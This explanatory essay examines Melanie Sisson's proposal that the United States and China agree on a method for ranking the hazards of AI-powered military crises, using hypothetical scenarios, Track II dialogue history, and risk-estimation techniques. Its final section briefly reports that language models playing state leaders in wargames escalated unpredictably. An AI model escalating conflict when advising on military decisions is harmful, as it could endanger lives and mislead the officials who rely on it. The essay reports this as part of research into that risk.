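# Agreeing on how to rank the hazards of AI-powered military crises

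## What an AI-powered military crisis is and what would be ranked

An AI-powered military crisis is a confrontation between states that starts with the failure or use of a military AI system. It might begin when a drone's software mistakes a trawler for a warship, or when a government uses AI to jam a neighbour's radar and gets a harsher reply than it expected. The description comes from Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2025. Sisson wanted the United States and China to cooperate against such crises. She argued that the form of their cooperation would depend on whether they could first agree on a method for ranking the hazards by how urgently they need rules. The hazards are the possible causes of a crisis and the possible reactions to it.

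Systems that could set off such a crisis are already in service. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a decision-support system as software that applies AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an operator uses Maven. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other feeds, 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. The operator picks one, compares the aircraft or weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times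 what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it helped choose the weapons as well as the targets.

NATO has acquired a version of Maven, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* names China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose militaries use AI in targeting. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems recommend targets. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*. Yuan (2026), surveying Chinese views, identifies data analysis, reconnaissance and unmanned combat as the leading uses of military AI, with generative models supplying information for commanders' decisions.

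### Where the proposal came from

Sisson's paper came out of a Track II dialogue, which is a set of unofficial talks between experts, often former officials, from rival states. Such talks are useful largely because they bind nobody. R. David Edelman, a member of the US team, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". He also said the talks rest on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other.

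The idea for the talks arose in July 2019 at a Tsinghua University forum. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that Brookings staff proposed it to a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a session on AI. The first round took place that October. The fourteenth brought more than 40 people to Munich in February 2026, with "AI risk stratification" on the agenda (CISS, 2026).

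Sisson's model seems to reflect some habits of the dialogue. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on the ways AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the talks, said at the Brookings event that a military has an incentive to cut corners on safety too if it thinks its rival doesn't know about these failures, and that the memos weakened the argument for doing so. Later, the teams played through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, made sure nobody could tell whether China or the United States had erred, and Sisson's crisis doesn't name a culprit either.

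Vocabulary was an obstacle from early on. The teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, and each side then issued its own glossary, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes. They did not try to write one shared set of definitions. At the February 2025 round, they put forward 20 terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The two sides were still working out terms for the hazards when Sisson proposed that the two countries rank them together.

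Three members of the dialogue replied to her in the same publication. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, had led the American delegation, and Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian were part of the Chinese one. Tsinghua's copy of the reply by Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, is dated 18 November. All three welcomed the framework, and Kahl and Sun proposed additions relevant to its categories.

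### The four phases

Sisson divided a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A hypothetical case at sea makes the sequence easier to follow.

Country A flies a surveillance drone over waters that Country B also claims. The drone's image-recognition model learned from too few pictures of small civilian ships in bad weather, and it labels a survey vessel from Country B as a missile boat. This is the initiation, and nobody outside Country A could have noticed anything yet.

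The label passes into Country A's decision-support system, which displays the ship as hostile and lists an armed drone as the nearest available weapon. An officer approves the strike and the drone fires. The strike makes the crisis visible to other states, but in Sisson's model they see only what a military platform did, whether the cause was a software failure or a deliberate use of AI.

The missile kills nine of the crew, and fuel from the wreck spreads towards the coast. Sisson's effects include harm to civilians, military capabilities, the natural environment, and the infrastructure that civil society and the economy rely on, so this strike already causes two of them.

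Country B now has to respond. It can try to limit the damage by sending rescue ships. It can engage the military it holds responsible, for instance by firing on Country A's nearest patrol boat. Or it can retaliate elsewhere, perhaps with a cyberattack on a port. Sisson treats the second and third responses as the ones that could escalate the crisis.

Chinese and European experts discussed a similar case, a misidentified civilian vessel, in a separate Track II dialogue. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) reports that their concerns included poor training data, automated decision-making, and the lack of any standard way for agencies and countries to communicate after an incident. Better software would not fix the communication problem.

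### The initiators

Sisson names three types of technical failure and four types of government use that could start a crisis. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Initiator | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical failure: identifiable error in the AI model | Engineers trace the wrong ship label to gaps in the training pictures. |
| Technical failure: unidentifiable error in the AI model (a "black box", or malicious AI) | A system recommends a strike and nobody can reconstruct why. |
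| Technical failure: unintentional signal distortion from the natural world, including space | A solar storm garbles satellite data, and the software reports a missile launch. |
| Government use: intentional disruption of function | A navy uses AI to flood a rival's coastal radar with false contacts. |
| Government use: intentional destruction of function, by cyber or physical means | AI-guided drones wreck the radar station. |
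| Government use: accidental or unauthorised disruption | A cyber tool aimed at a military network spreads to air traffic control. |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorised destruction | A local commander launches an armed drone swarm without permission. |

The four types of use depend on words that Sisson left undefined. Kahl suggested that the two governments agree on what counts as intentional or accidental disruption and destruction, and they would probably need to do so before they could rank these items. The list also omits terrorists or criminals who interfere with a military system. Sun's reply would include them, since he proposed sorting risks by whether they start with government decisions, interventions by non-state actors, or flaws in the technology.

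### How a response starts a new cycle

The response phase matters so much because the harmed state also has AI-enabled systems. Suppose Country B puts its coastal air defences on alert after the sinking, and their software classifies one of Country A's rescue aircraft as a bomber. If the defences fire, Country B's response initiates a second crisis, with the roles reversed and both militaries now expecting an attack.

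Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish two ways AI could enter a decision to use force, either of which could occur in a military crisis. In automated self-defence, a machine carries out the response itself. With decision support, people still decide, but they use predictions or recommendations from software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of response options that narrow the choices they consider. Cohen, in *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the speed of such crises with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Unlike financial markets, states in a crisis have no authority that can step in.

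The American team's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (Brookings, 2024) calls the extreme case an "out of control" crisis. In one form it describes, the design or failure of a military AI system sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot halt quickly or at all.

The stakes are highest in nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Joshua Keating observed on a Lawfare podcast that a US president might have 30 minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which is why faster analysis is attractive. Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) regards integrating AI into these systems as the most serious long-term risk of military AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more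 sceptical and points out that leaders have strong reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves; in China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission has sole authority. Both views can be right, because a leader may keep the decision while software sorts the warning data, and would then have very little time to question a false alarm in that data.

None of this makes a spiral inevitable. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* objects that arguments of this kind generally rely on strong assumptions that uncertainty makes things worse. A government might hold back because it cannot predict what its rival's machines will do.

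### Governance and preparedness

Sisson distinguishes governance from preparedness. Governance is meant to make crises less likely by requiring or prohibiting certain behaviour, through anything from joint statements to binding agreements. Preparedness is meant to reduce the harm from crises that happen anyway. In the case at sea, a rule against firing on a ship because of a software label alone would be governance, and a standing arrangement for joint search and rescue would be preparedness.

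A hotline is harder to classify. If Country A calls within the hour to admit a mistake, the call comes too late to save the crew, but it may still prevent the retaliation that would start a second cycle. Sisson counts measures that improve communication as governance, which makes sense because her definition of governance covers responses as well as initiators.

The ranking would therefore contain ten headings, seven for initiators and three for responses, and each can arise in several kinds of system. Even with only the three kinds that Sisson gives as examples (surveillance, command and control, and cyber activity), that makes thirty hazards, not counting specific variations, which is too many for two governments to negotiate over at once.

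### Two cases that strain the categories

Sisson deliberately kept the model simple. In her closing comment, she complained that most discussion of military AI is either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to yield general principles. She offered the model as a way to structure a conversation and did not claim that it could predict anything. Negotiators would still have to decide where a given case belongs, and some cases don't fit the model well.

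The officer who approved the strike on the survey ship might have had forty seconds, a screen that marked the ship as hostile and a queue of other targets waiting. Formally, a human still made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said in March 2026, in a statement quoted by CSET, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Sun responds to such assurances by arguing that in many systems nominally under human control, the human's role has shrunk to formal approval with little real opportunity to intervene. Erskine and Miller cite automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow computer outputs, and expect it to grow as people credit AI systems with a capacity for judgement that the systems lack.

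Speed alone does not show whether a review was real. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work in parallel, and CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. The Brookings glossary's definition of meaningful human control is a better test. It requires an informed, conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained operators. The officer with forty seconds probably fails the first two requirements.

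The initiator in this case is unclear. The model made an identifiable error, so the case looks like a technical failure, but the officer also gave an authorised order to destroy a ship, which looks like intentional destruction. Sisson's general description of government use covers uses that are "unknowingly" dangerous, but none of her four types separates an authorised strike on the wrong target from an authorised attack on the right one. Negotiators who file the case under model error will turn to testing and training data, while those who file it under government use will want rules on how a person must review a recommendation. Filing it under both would count it twice and distort any ranking based on the number of scenarios. It is probably cleaner to record the model error as the initiator and the empty review as a safeguard that failed before the action.

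The other difficulty is that Country B may be unable to verify Country A's explanation. Its government knows that a missile hit an unarmed ship in disputed waters, and Country A blames the software. Cohen discusses a similar hypothetical from the scholar Nathan Leys, in which a Russian air-defence system near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military plane. Moscow says that its autonomous monitoring system may have malfunctioned. Turkey cannot check this, and it calls for US military action under the NATO treaty. Cohen adds that a state that attacked on purpose could tell the same story. Kahl notes in his reply to Sisson that outsiders can hardly distinguish a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not, so Country B may also be unable to confirm that AI was involved at all.

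This is a technical failure on Sisson's list, but Country B believes it is intentional destruction and will respond accordingly. A ranking of initiators alone could place a minor software fault near the bottom, even though the worst damage would come from the other side misreading it. The Brookings glossary comes closer to describing the hazard, since its definition of an out-of-control crisis includes situations in which governments have low confidence in their ability to tell whether another state's escalation is intentional. Sun proposed crisis communication channels with technical means of verifying that a failure was genuine. These would help Country B believe a true explanation, but that might not be enough. Cohen observes that even when both sides accept that a machine malfunctioned, the losses may be severe enough to create pressures that lead to a crisis.

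## The argument that a ranking method must be agreed first

Sisson's central claim is that how states cooperate against AI-powered crises "will depend upon whether they first can agree on a method" for ranking the initiators and responses. She also wrote that governance measures must rest on a "mutually acceptable, analytical method" if they are to be "durable and effective". She gave no step-by-step argument for either claim, but one can be reconstructed.

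1. Governments have little diplomatic attention and few technical staff to spare for military AI. (Reconstructed.)
2. They must therefore govern some hazards before others. (Reconstructed. Sisson discusses how to prioritise hazards and takes the need to do so for granted.)
3. If one state imposes its own order of priority on the other, that order will not last. (Reconstructed from her condition that both sides accept the method.)
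4. Governance will last and work only if it rests on a ranking method that both sides accept. (Sisson's.)
5. States must therefore agree on a method before they can cooperate durably. (Sisson's conclusion, with "durably" carried over from step 4.)

### Five things to agree on

Two governments could agree on the list of hazards, the ranking method, the data they feed into it, the resulting ranking, or the first measure to adopt. They can settle one of these and still dispute the rest. The five are easy to confuse because an orderly negotiation would settle them in sequence. The table shows how Country A and Country B, the two states in the hypothetical case of the sunken survey ship, might reach one agreement without the others.

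| They agree on | They still disagree |
|---|---|
| The list of hazards | Both write down the same thirty hazards. A wants to sort them by risk and B by maturity. |
| The method | Both want to rank by risk. They have not decided which systems to include, and neither will show the other its accident records. |
| The data | Both accept a study predicting that navies will have autonomous drone swarms within two years. A concludes that swarms are urgent. B cares only about how many civilians they could kill. |
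| The ranking | Both put false missile warnings first, A because the damage would be greatest and B because the software is already in service. |
| The first measure | Both open a telephone line for reporting accidents. They have ranked nothing. |

A shared ranking requires some overlap between two governments' lists of hazards, but the governments can agree on the top three while disagreeing about whether a dozen others belong on the list.

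Sisson wants agreement on the method, which may be easier to reach than agreement on the ranking itself. In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, the political theorist Christian List (2002) distinguished between people who want the same outcome and people who only see a question in the same terms. For example, two councillors might both see a planning dispute as town against countryside and still want opposite outcomes. List thought discussion was more likely to produce agreement on what the relevant questions are than on their answers.

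That is encouraging for Sisson, but in List's account people first have to choose the dimension on which to compare their options, then place the options along it and work out which position they prefer. List considered choosing the dimension, which is a judgement about what matters, much more demanding than placing the options, which he regarded as largely a factual matter. Choosing whether to rank hazards by risk or by maturity is that sort of judgement.

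List and his colleagues found some evidence that discussion helps by comparing people's opinions before and after weekends of organised debate. Opinions lined up better along a common dimension afterwards in each of a set of polls on energy provision in Texas, and at least as well as before in an Australian poll on the monarchy. However, the participants were private citizens with no military secrets to protect.

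The benefit is also smaller for two states than for an electorate. List was interested in majority voting, which can produce cycles. If three states rank three hazards in rotating orders, a majority will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so none wins. A shared dimension prevents this. It might therefore help in a large forum such as the United Nations, but the United States and China do not settle things between them by vote, so they would still have to bargain over the answer even if they saw the question in the same terms.

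### A strong and a weak reading

On a strong reading, Sisson claims that states without an agreed method will not cooperate at all. That would be false if any two rivals had adopted a measure against military AI hazards, or against something comparable, without first agreeing how to rank the dangers. The Cold War is the obvious place to look for such a case, and Kahl pointed to its arms control agreements in his reply.

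On the weak reading, states can cooperate without a method, but an agreed one makes their cooperation last longer and directs it at the hazards that matter most. To refute that, someone would have to compare many agreements, not just one, and find that those built on a shared method collapsed and missed serious hazards as often as the others. Nobody can do this for military AI yet because, as the Global Challenges Foundation points out, states have no shared framework for assessing its risks. Even a good comparison would be hard to interpret, since rivals who agree on a method probably trust each other more to begin with, and their agreements might last longer for that reason alone.

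Sisson's own wording, that governance must rest on a shared method to be durable and effective, falls somewhere between the two. It implies that states can sign agreements without such a method, but that those agreements will lapse or fail to work. A single lasting and effective agreement made without one would refute this too.

Her other remarks are closer to the weak reading. She wrote that policymakers must not use uncertainty about the methods as an excuse for inaction. After the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, she told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. The two sides had not yet agreed on the threshold for an incident, let alone a ranking of hazards. Their agreement to set up a channel without one counts somewhat against the strong reading,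 although a promise to open a channel falls short of durable cooperation.

### Testing the premises

Staff and attention are in short supply, at least for AI in general. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the officials who know how to test advanced models are often not the ones with the power to make decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a leading role on the American side, but his department has little experience with AI and his small staff must coordinate with many other agencies. The largest group of government testers works at CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department that has no regulatory power. In China, several ministries, the security services and the military all have a stake, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

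Asia Society blames this gap for the disappearance of the official channel that the two governments opened in Geneva in 2024. Generalist diplomats and White House staff had run the channel. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, agrees that both governments still need to build a lot of capacity. Both accounts deal mainly with commercial models. The two militaries have their own engineers, but may be reluctant to send them to meet their counterparts.

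This shortage also counts against Sisson's conclusion. The specialists who could work out a ranking method are the same people who could draft a testing standard or staff an incident channel. If they spend two years on the method, they will have to delay the other work.

It is hard to dispute that governments must address some hazards before others, but they can start with the easiest rather than the most urgent. Xiao proposes roughly this approach for the official talks, describing misuse of AI by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and the effects of AI on children, jobs and education as perhaps the easiest place to show goodwill. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun advises the two countries to deepen the principles they already share on military matters before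 rushing into substantive military talks.

Negotiators have good reason to consider how easily a hazard can be reduced as well as how urgent it is. Kahl warned that even if the two countries agree on what to prioritise, they may find no workable way to reduce the risk. Civilian and military networks are likely to contain the same kinds of AI software, and inspections thorough enough to tell an AI-enabled drone from an ordinary one could expose secrets. The top-ranked hazard might therefore be one that no verifiable rule can address, and negotiators would then have to move down the list anyway.

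Some measures also make it unnecessary to choose between hazards. A channel for reporting accidents is useful whether the cause was a flawed model, a solar storm or a commander who exceeded his orders.

Efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons show both the appeal and the drawback of starting from a measure. According to SIPRI (2025), these efforts have centred on keeping a human in the loop in nuclear command and control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control in a 2022 working paper. Governments can accept that commitment without a common way of ranking hazards, though these three are allies and had less to overcome than rivals would. But SIPRI also observes that the focus has stayed the same while AI capabilities have accelerated. A defender of the weak reading could reply that a proper comparison of hazards might have drawn attention earlier to other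 hazards, such as errors in the warning data that reach the human in the loop.

The claim that an imposed ranking will not last is plausible but not very relevant to the United States and China, since neither can impose one on the other. But one side can set the agenda when the other hasn't offered one. Xiao complains that Beijing has not publicly set out clear objectives for the official dialogue and has left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Chinese officials might well lose interest in such an agenda once it required them to give something up.

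The argument is weakest where it moves from the need for an agreed order to the need for a shared method. Two sides can agree on an order without using any method to produce it. Country A's delegation might agree to discuss Country B's main worry this year if B agrees to discuss A's next year. Both would then accept the order without having to accept each other's reasons for it.

A method might still do better than a trade of this kind because the hazards keep changing. When a new type of system appears, delegations with a method can apply it instead of starting again, as they would have to if they had traded favours. This would also explain how Sisson could insist on a shared method while conceding that there is no basis for expecting any one of her three to work better than the others, since she needs only that both sides use the same one.

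However, durability depends on much else. The US and Chinese defence ministries have an emergency telephone link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that China left it dormant during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and again during the 2023 balloon incident. China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several related military dialogues in retaliation for the Pelosi visit, which made the link practically unusable. A shared ranking of hazards would probably not have persuaded anyone to use it. Sun argued more generally, in his reply to Sisson, that even the most sophisticated ranking will not bring stability without political trust and legal norms.

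### Measures worth taking under any ranking

Kahl suggested that the two governments look for "no-regrets" measures, presumably meaning measures that both would want whichever hazard they ranked first. If there are enough of these, the governments can begin without a ranking method and argue about priorities later.

Some of his proposals fit the description well. He suggests that the two sides promise never to fake each other's official messages with AI, and that they agree on ways to verify text and voice. Country B would benefit from this in any crisis, because it would know that the call explaining the lost ship really came from Country A's government. He makes a similar proposal for standard communication procedures when an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects.

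Others depend more on what a government fears. Kahl would have each side notify the other of military exercises that involve AI, such as those with drone swarms, and share the safety lessons afterwards. These steps would do little about a solar storm that garbles satellite data. He also proposed that a human must authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one navy shadows another's ships, and that neither country should use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control. These may be excellent ideas, but they take options away from a military, and a government that valued those options could regret the promise. Kahl acknowledged that transparency can create real or perceived vulnerabilities.

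The measures also need the same few specialists. Kahl listed eight measures, and a government that could staff only two or three would have to choose. It could choose by cost or ease, but if it wanted to prevent the most harm, it would still have to compare the hazards.

Kahl called the questions behind Sisson's three methods vital for the two countries to discuss, and he didn't present his own list as an alternative to her framework. His first proposal was that they jointly classify failures and incidents by risk, volume and time, which correspond to her three methods. The two countries could then start collecting common data before deciding which of the three should determine the ranking.

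### Agreeing on an outcome without agreeing on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gave a more general reason to doubt that agreement on a method has to come first. He observed that judges and legislators often agree on particular questions while disagreeing about the principles behind them. People can vote for the same law to protect endangered species even if some value the species for their own sake and others because they keep ecosystems stable or might yield medicines. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement.

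One of his examples is the commission that wrote the US federal sentencing guidelines. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by severity and punish them accordingly, but the members ranked the crimes differently. Sentences could also have crept upwards, because some member would always insist that the crime under discussion was worse than those already ranked. Others proposed setting sentences by how well they deterred crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to differences in crime. The commission eventually based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences courts had been handing down.

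Two governments that tried to rank military AI hazards may disagree about which harms are worst, and they lack the data to estimate how likely each crisis is. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein wrote that people who disagree about an abstraction tend to move to something more particular. For the two governments, that would mean putting aside the choice between risk and maturity and asking whether each wants a rule for, say, drones that approach the other's ships.

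Sunstein also thought that such agreements suit people with limited time and capacity, which makes the staff shortage a reason to skip choosing a method rather than a reason to choose one first. Under such agreements, a side also gives up less when it loses an argument. If China accepts an American proposal on drones without accepting an American ranking method, it can still reason in its own way about the next hazard.

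The sentencing case is less damaging to Sisson's argument than it first appears, though. The commissioners failed to agree on a theory of punishment, but they did agree to follow past practice, which is itself a method. Two governments could likewise adopt ranking by maturity for different reasons. One might find the other methods too speculative, while the other might favor it because its rival has more AI-enabled systems in service, and rules for those would be negotiated first. Sisson requires both sides to accept a method but doesn't say they must have the same reasons. The commission also had the advantage of a long record of past sentences to average, which the two governments lack.

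Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They named the global regulation of military AI as an area where researchers who worry about near-term harms could work with those who worry about long-term ones. They recommended such agreements where a disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. The US–China case seems to meet both conditions.

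They acknowledged that such an agreement can be fragile, because the parties have never established where their reasons differ. Suppose Country A supports human control over nuclear launches because it thinks the software is unreliable, and Country B because it believes no machine should make such a decision. If tests later show that the software makes fewer mistakes than officers do, Country A will no longer have its reason, and Country B may not anticipate the change. A shared ranking method might have exposed the difference earlier.

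Stix and Maas also regarded these agreements as a stopgap that could cut short a discussion that might have led to a better policy. They most feared agreement on vague principles, which hides the disagreement and changes nothing in practice, so they proposed tying any agreement to concrete actions. A duty to report an accidental strike within an hour would meet that standard, but a commitment to "responsible military AI" would not. Even a concrete agreement can be a bad one, and Sunstein conceded that the sentencing commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by copying past practice.

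### Whether agreeing on a method needs the trust it should create

Another objection is that the argument is circular. A shared method is supposed to help rivals cooperate, but they may need to trust each other before they can agree on one. Each will suspect the other of favouring a method that ranks its opponent's best weapons as the most hazardous.

In a reply to Sisson, Xiao argued that confidence-building measures on AI require the two countries to escape the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, and that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way to do so. But Xiao also called building a hierarchy of risks "a constructive starting point", because rigorous academic discussion can reduce misperceptions. On this view, working on the ranking together would be useful even if the two countries didn't finish it, because it would start them talking.

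The answer works if discussing a method takes less trust than adopting one, and it probably does. Experts can debate whether maturity is a better guide than risk without revealing secrets or binding their governments. Trust becomes necessary later, when each side has to supply data on its own systems and accept a ranking that might restrict them. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao lists discussing terminology and risk frameworks among several modest steps that could rebuild a minimal level of trust, and calls for a willingness to engage even without that trust. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* similarly makes shared definitions and classifications one of the dialogue's tasks, so the two governments could begin without them.

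The record of the Track II dialogue gives this answer some support. Xiao and colleagues count three reports on terminology from each side during years when relations were often poor, so distrust did not prevent the experts from discussing concepts. But the two sides wrote separate glossaries, and a ranking method is useful only if both sides use the same one.

Confidence gained in negotiations does not necessarily carry over into a crisis, either. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that China values negotiating crisis communication mechanisms as a way to improve relations, and cites experts who think its leaders are sceptical of rapid communication itself. In 2020, after a period of poor relations that included the closure of China's consulate in Houston, the United States and China set up a working group on crisis communications. The telephone link still went unused in 2022.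 A joint ranking exercise could likewise produce good meetings and a document that nobody consults in an emergency.

Experts can also achieve only so much by themselves, because discussing method won't make governments show the restraint that official talks may need. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao expects meaningful progress in those talks to depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

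Sisson's closing comment suggests she expected a delay between the experts' work and any agreement. She wanted the model to shift people's attention from descriptions of real and imagined events to the concepts and values on which leaders will have to decide. She also hoped it would help well-intentioned people in both countries prepare "for a path forward, when the time is right". If she did expect a delay, "first" could mean that experts should work on the method now, while relations are too poor for much else, so that officials have something to use when relations improve. In the meantime, the two governments could go ahead with an incident channel or any other measure they both want.

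## Ranking by probability and seriousness

Two governments choosing a ranking method would probably try risk first. Sisson defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that software that mislabels ships has a 10% chance of causing a lethal strike in a given year, and that the strike would kill nine people. The risk is 0.9 expected deaths a year. If a false missile warning has a 0.01% chance of starting a war in the same year, and the war would kill a million people, the risk is 100 expected deaths a year. The false warning therefore ranks higher, even though it is a thousand times less likely to cause deaths.

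The formula is popular because it puts frequent accidents and rare disasters on one scale, and safety engineers have long used it for that. In his reply to Sisson, Sun called the risk-based approach a necessary starting point and thought that shared perceptions of risk could help align states with different strategic priorities. Governments also need less precise data to rank hazards than insurers do to set premiums, because the order stays the same if every probability is wrong by the same factor.

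### Why the probabilities are missing

Sisson concedes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any one AI-powered crisis, or even of a broad category of them. Sun calls the probability incalculable because there is too little data on real AI failures in military settings. Nobody outside a military can calculate a failure rate for targeting software, because few failures are on the public record and the number of uses is usually secret. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* points out that an algorithm would also find few patterns in wars and militarised crises because there have been so few of them, and human analysts have the same few cases to work from.

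Even complete records would go out of date, because AI developers now release new models every few months. Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that a ship-recognition model makes a dangerous error less than once in a thousand uses. They need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without such an error, because a model that fails once in a thousand times still has a 5% chance of passing them all. If the developer retrains the model after 1,500 trials, the engineers must start again or assume that the new version is no worse.

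Better testing would not help estimate the probability of hazards that depend on human choices. Four of Sisson's seven initiators are government uses of AI, and two of those are intentional. The chance that a navy will flood a rival's radar with false contacts depends on what its government wants, what it expects to get away with and who is in office. That chance can also change in response to the estimate itself. A government that sees a high estimate may harden its radars, which makes the attack less attractive, or may strike first.

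### Expert estimates

The quickest substitute for data is expert elicitation, or asking specialists for the probability. A panel might estimate the chance that a misidentified ship leads to an exchange of fire between two navies within five years. Careful organisers ask for ranges, test the experts on questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who answer accurately.

Experts can draw on knowledge of both software and politics, and no database of failures combines the two. But an expert who does well on test questions may do badly on a kind of crisis that has never happened. Experts' answers can also be hard to combine. If half the panel says one in ten and the other half says one in 10,000, the ordinary average is about one in 20. The geometric mean, which many analysts prefer for probabilities that differ this much, is about one in 316. That 16-fold difference could easily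 move a hazard several places up or down a ranking. Sun complained that current rating systems rely largely on subjective expert judgement, and wanted standardised evaluation that draws on data.

### Fault trees and near misses

A fault tree breaks an accident down into the events that must happen for it to occur. In the hypothetical case at sea, Country A's drone sinks the survey ship only if the software mislabels it and the officer misses the mistake. If the software mislabels the ship on one patrol in 1,000 and the officer misses one mistake in ten, the ship sinks on one patrol in 10,000.

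This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. The bad weather that causes software errors may also blur the officer's picture, and an officer who trusts the software will look less carefully. If officers miss half of the errors that occur in bad weather, the true figure could be as high as one patrol in 2,000. A fault tree with rough numbers is still useful because it shows which step a rule should target, but it leaves out any failure its designers didn't think of.

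In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied the technique to a closely related problem, the chance that American or Russian leaders would mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack. They combined fault trees with Poisson processes, which describe events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If false alarms occur at a rate of λ a year and each has a probability p of leading to a launch, mistaken launches occur at a rate of λp a year, and the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λpt). They used public information about warning systems and near misses to estimate the probability of a US–Russia crisis, the rate of false alarms and how leaders might respond.

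The historical record only loosely limits estimates of the probability of inadvertent nuclear war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) assumes that the warning systems and launch procedures had been in place since about 1975, which gave 37 years of history without such a war. If the annual probability was constant, that record is compatible with any value from almost zero to about 8%, since even at 8% there would be roughly a one-in-twenty chance of 37 years without a war. At 8%, a war within a decade would be more likely than not, whereas near zero, governments could reasonably give other hazards priority.

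Dividing the path to war into steps lets analysts use more evidence, but the uncertainties of the steps multiply. Suppose again, with invented figures, that serious false alarms occur between once a decade and once a year, that between 1% and 10% of them arrive during a crisis, and that leaders would launch in between 0.1% and 10% of those cases. The annual probability of war would then lie between one in a million and one in a hundred. All three steps are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so a careful analysis would report a narrower range, but probably one that still spans a factor of hundreds.

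Records of near misses can narrow the estimates for some of the steps. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* includes training exercises, weather phenomena and malfunctions among the events that a country could misread, and a record of such events shows how often the first step occurs. It is much less useful for estimating the last step, because every case on record ended without a war. A hundred false alarms that officers caught could mean that the warning system is unreliable, that the officers are good at their jobs, or both. Barrett and his colleagues also found little public data on how often American officers held conferences to assess possible attacks, or on the Soviet and Russian equivalents.

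Military AI is a harder case. The nuclear analysts studied two countries, one type of accident and equipment that they could treat as unchanged for decades. Near misses with AI can also easily go unrecorded, for example when an officer rejects a wrong label and moves on to the next target.

### Simulated crises

Simulations can generate a large number of crises, which history lacks. Most recent ones use large language models as the leaders or advisers of states, because models are cheap to run and can play the same crisis hundreds of times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reported unpredictable escalation in early wargames of this kind and urged great caution before any military use.

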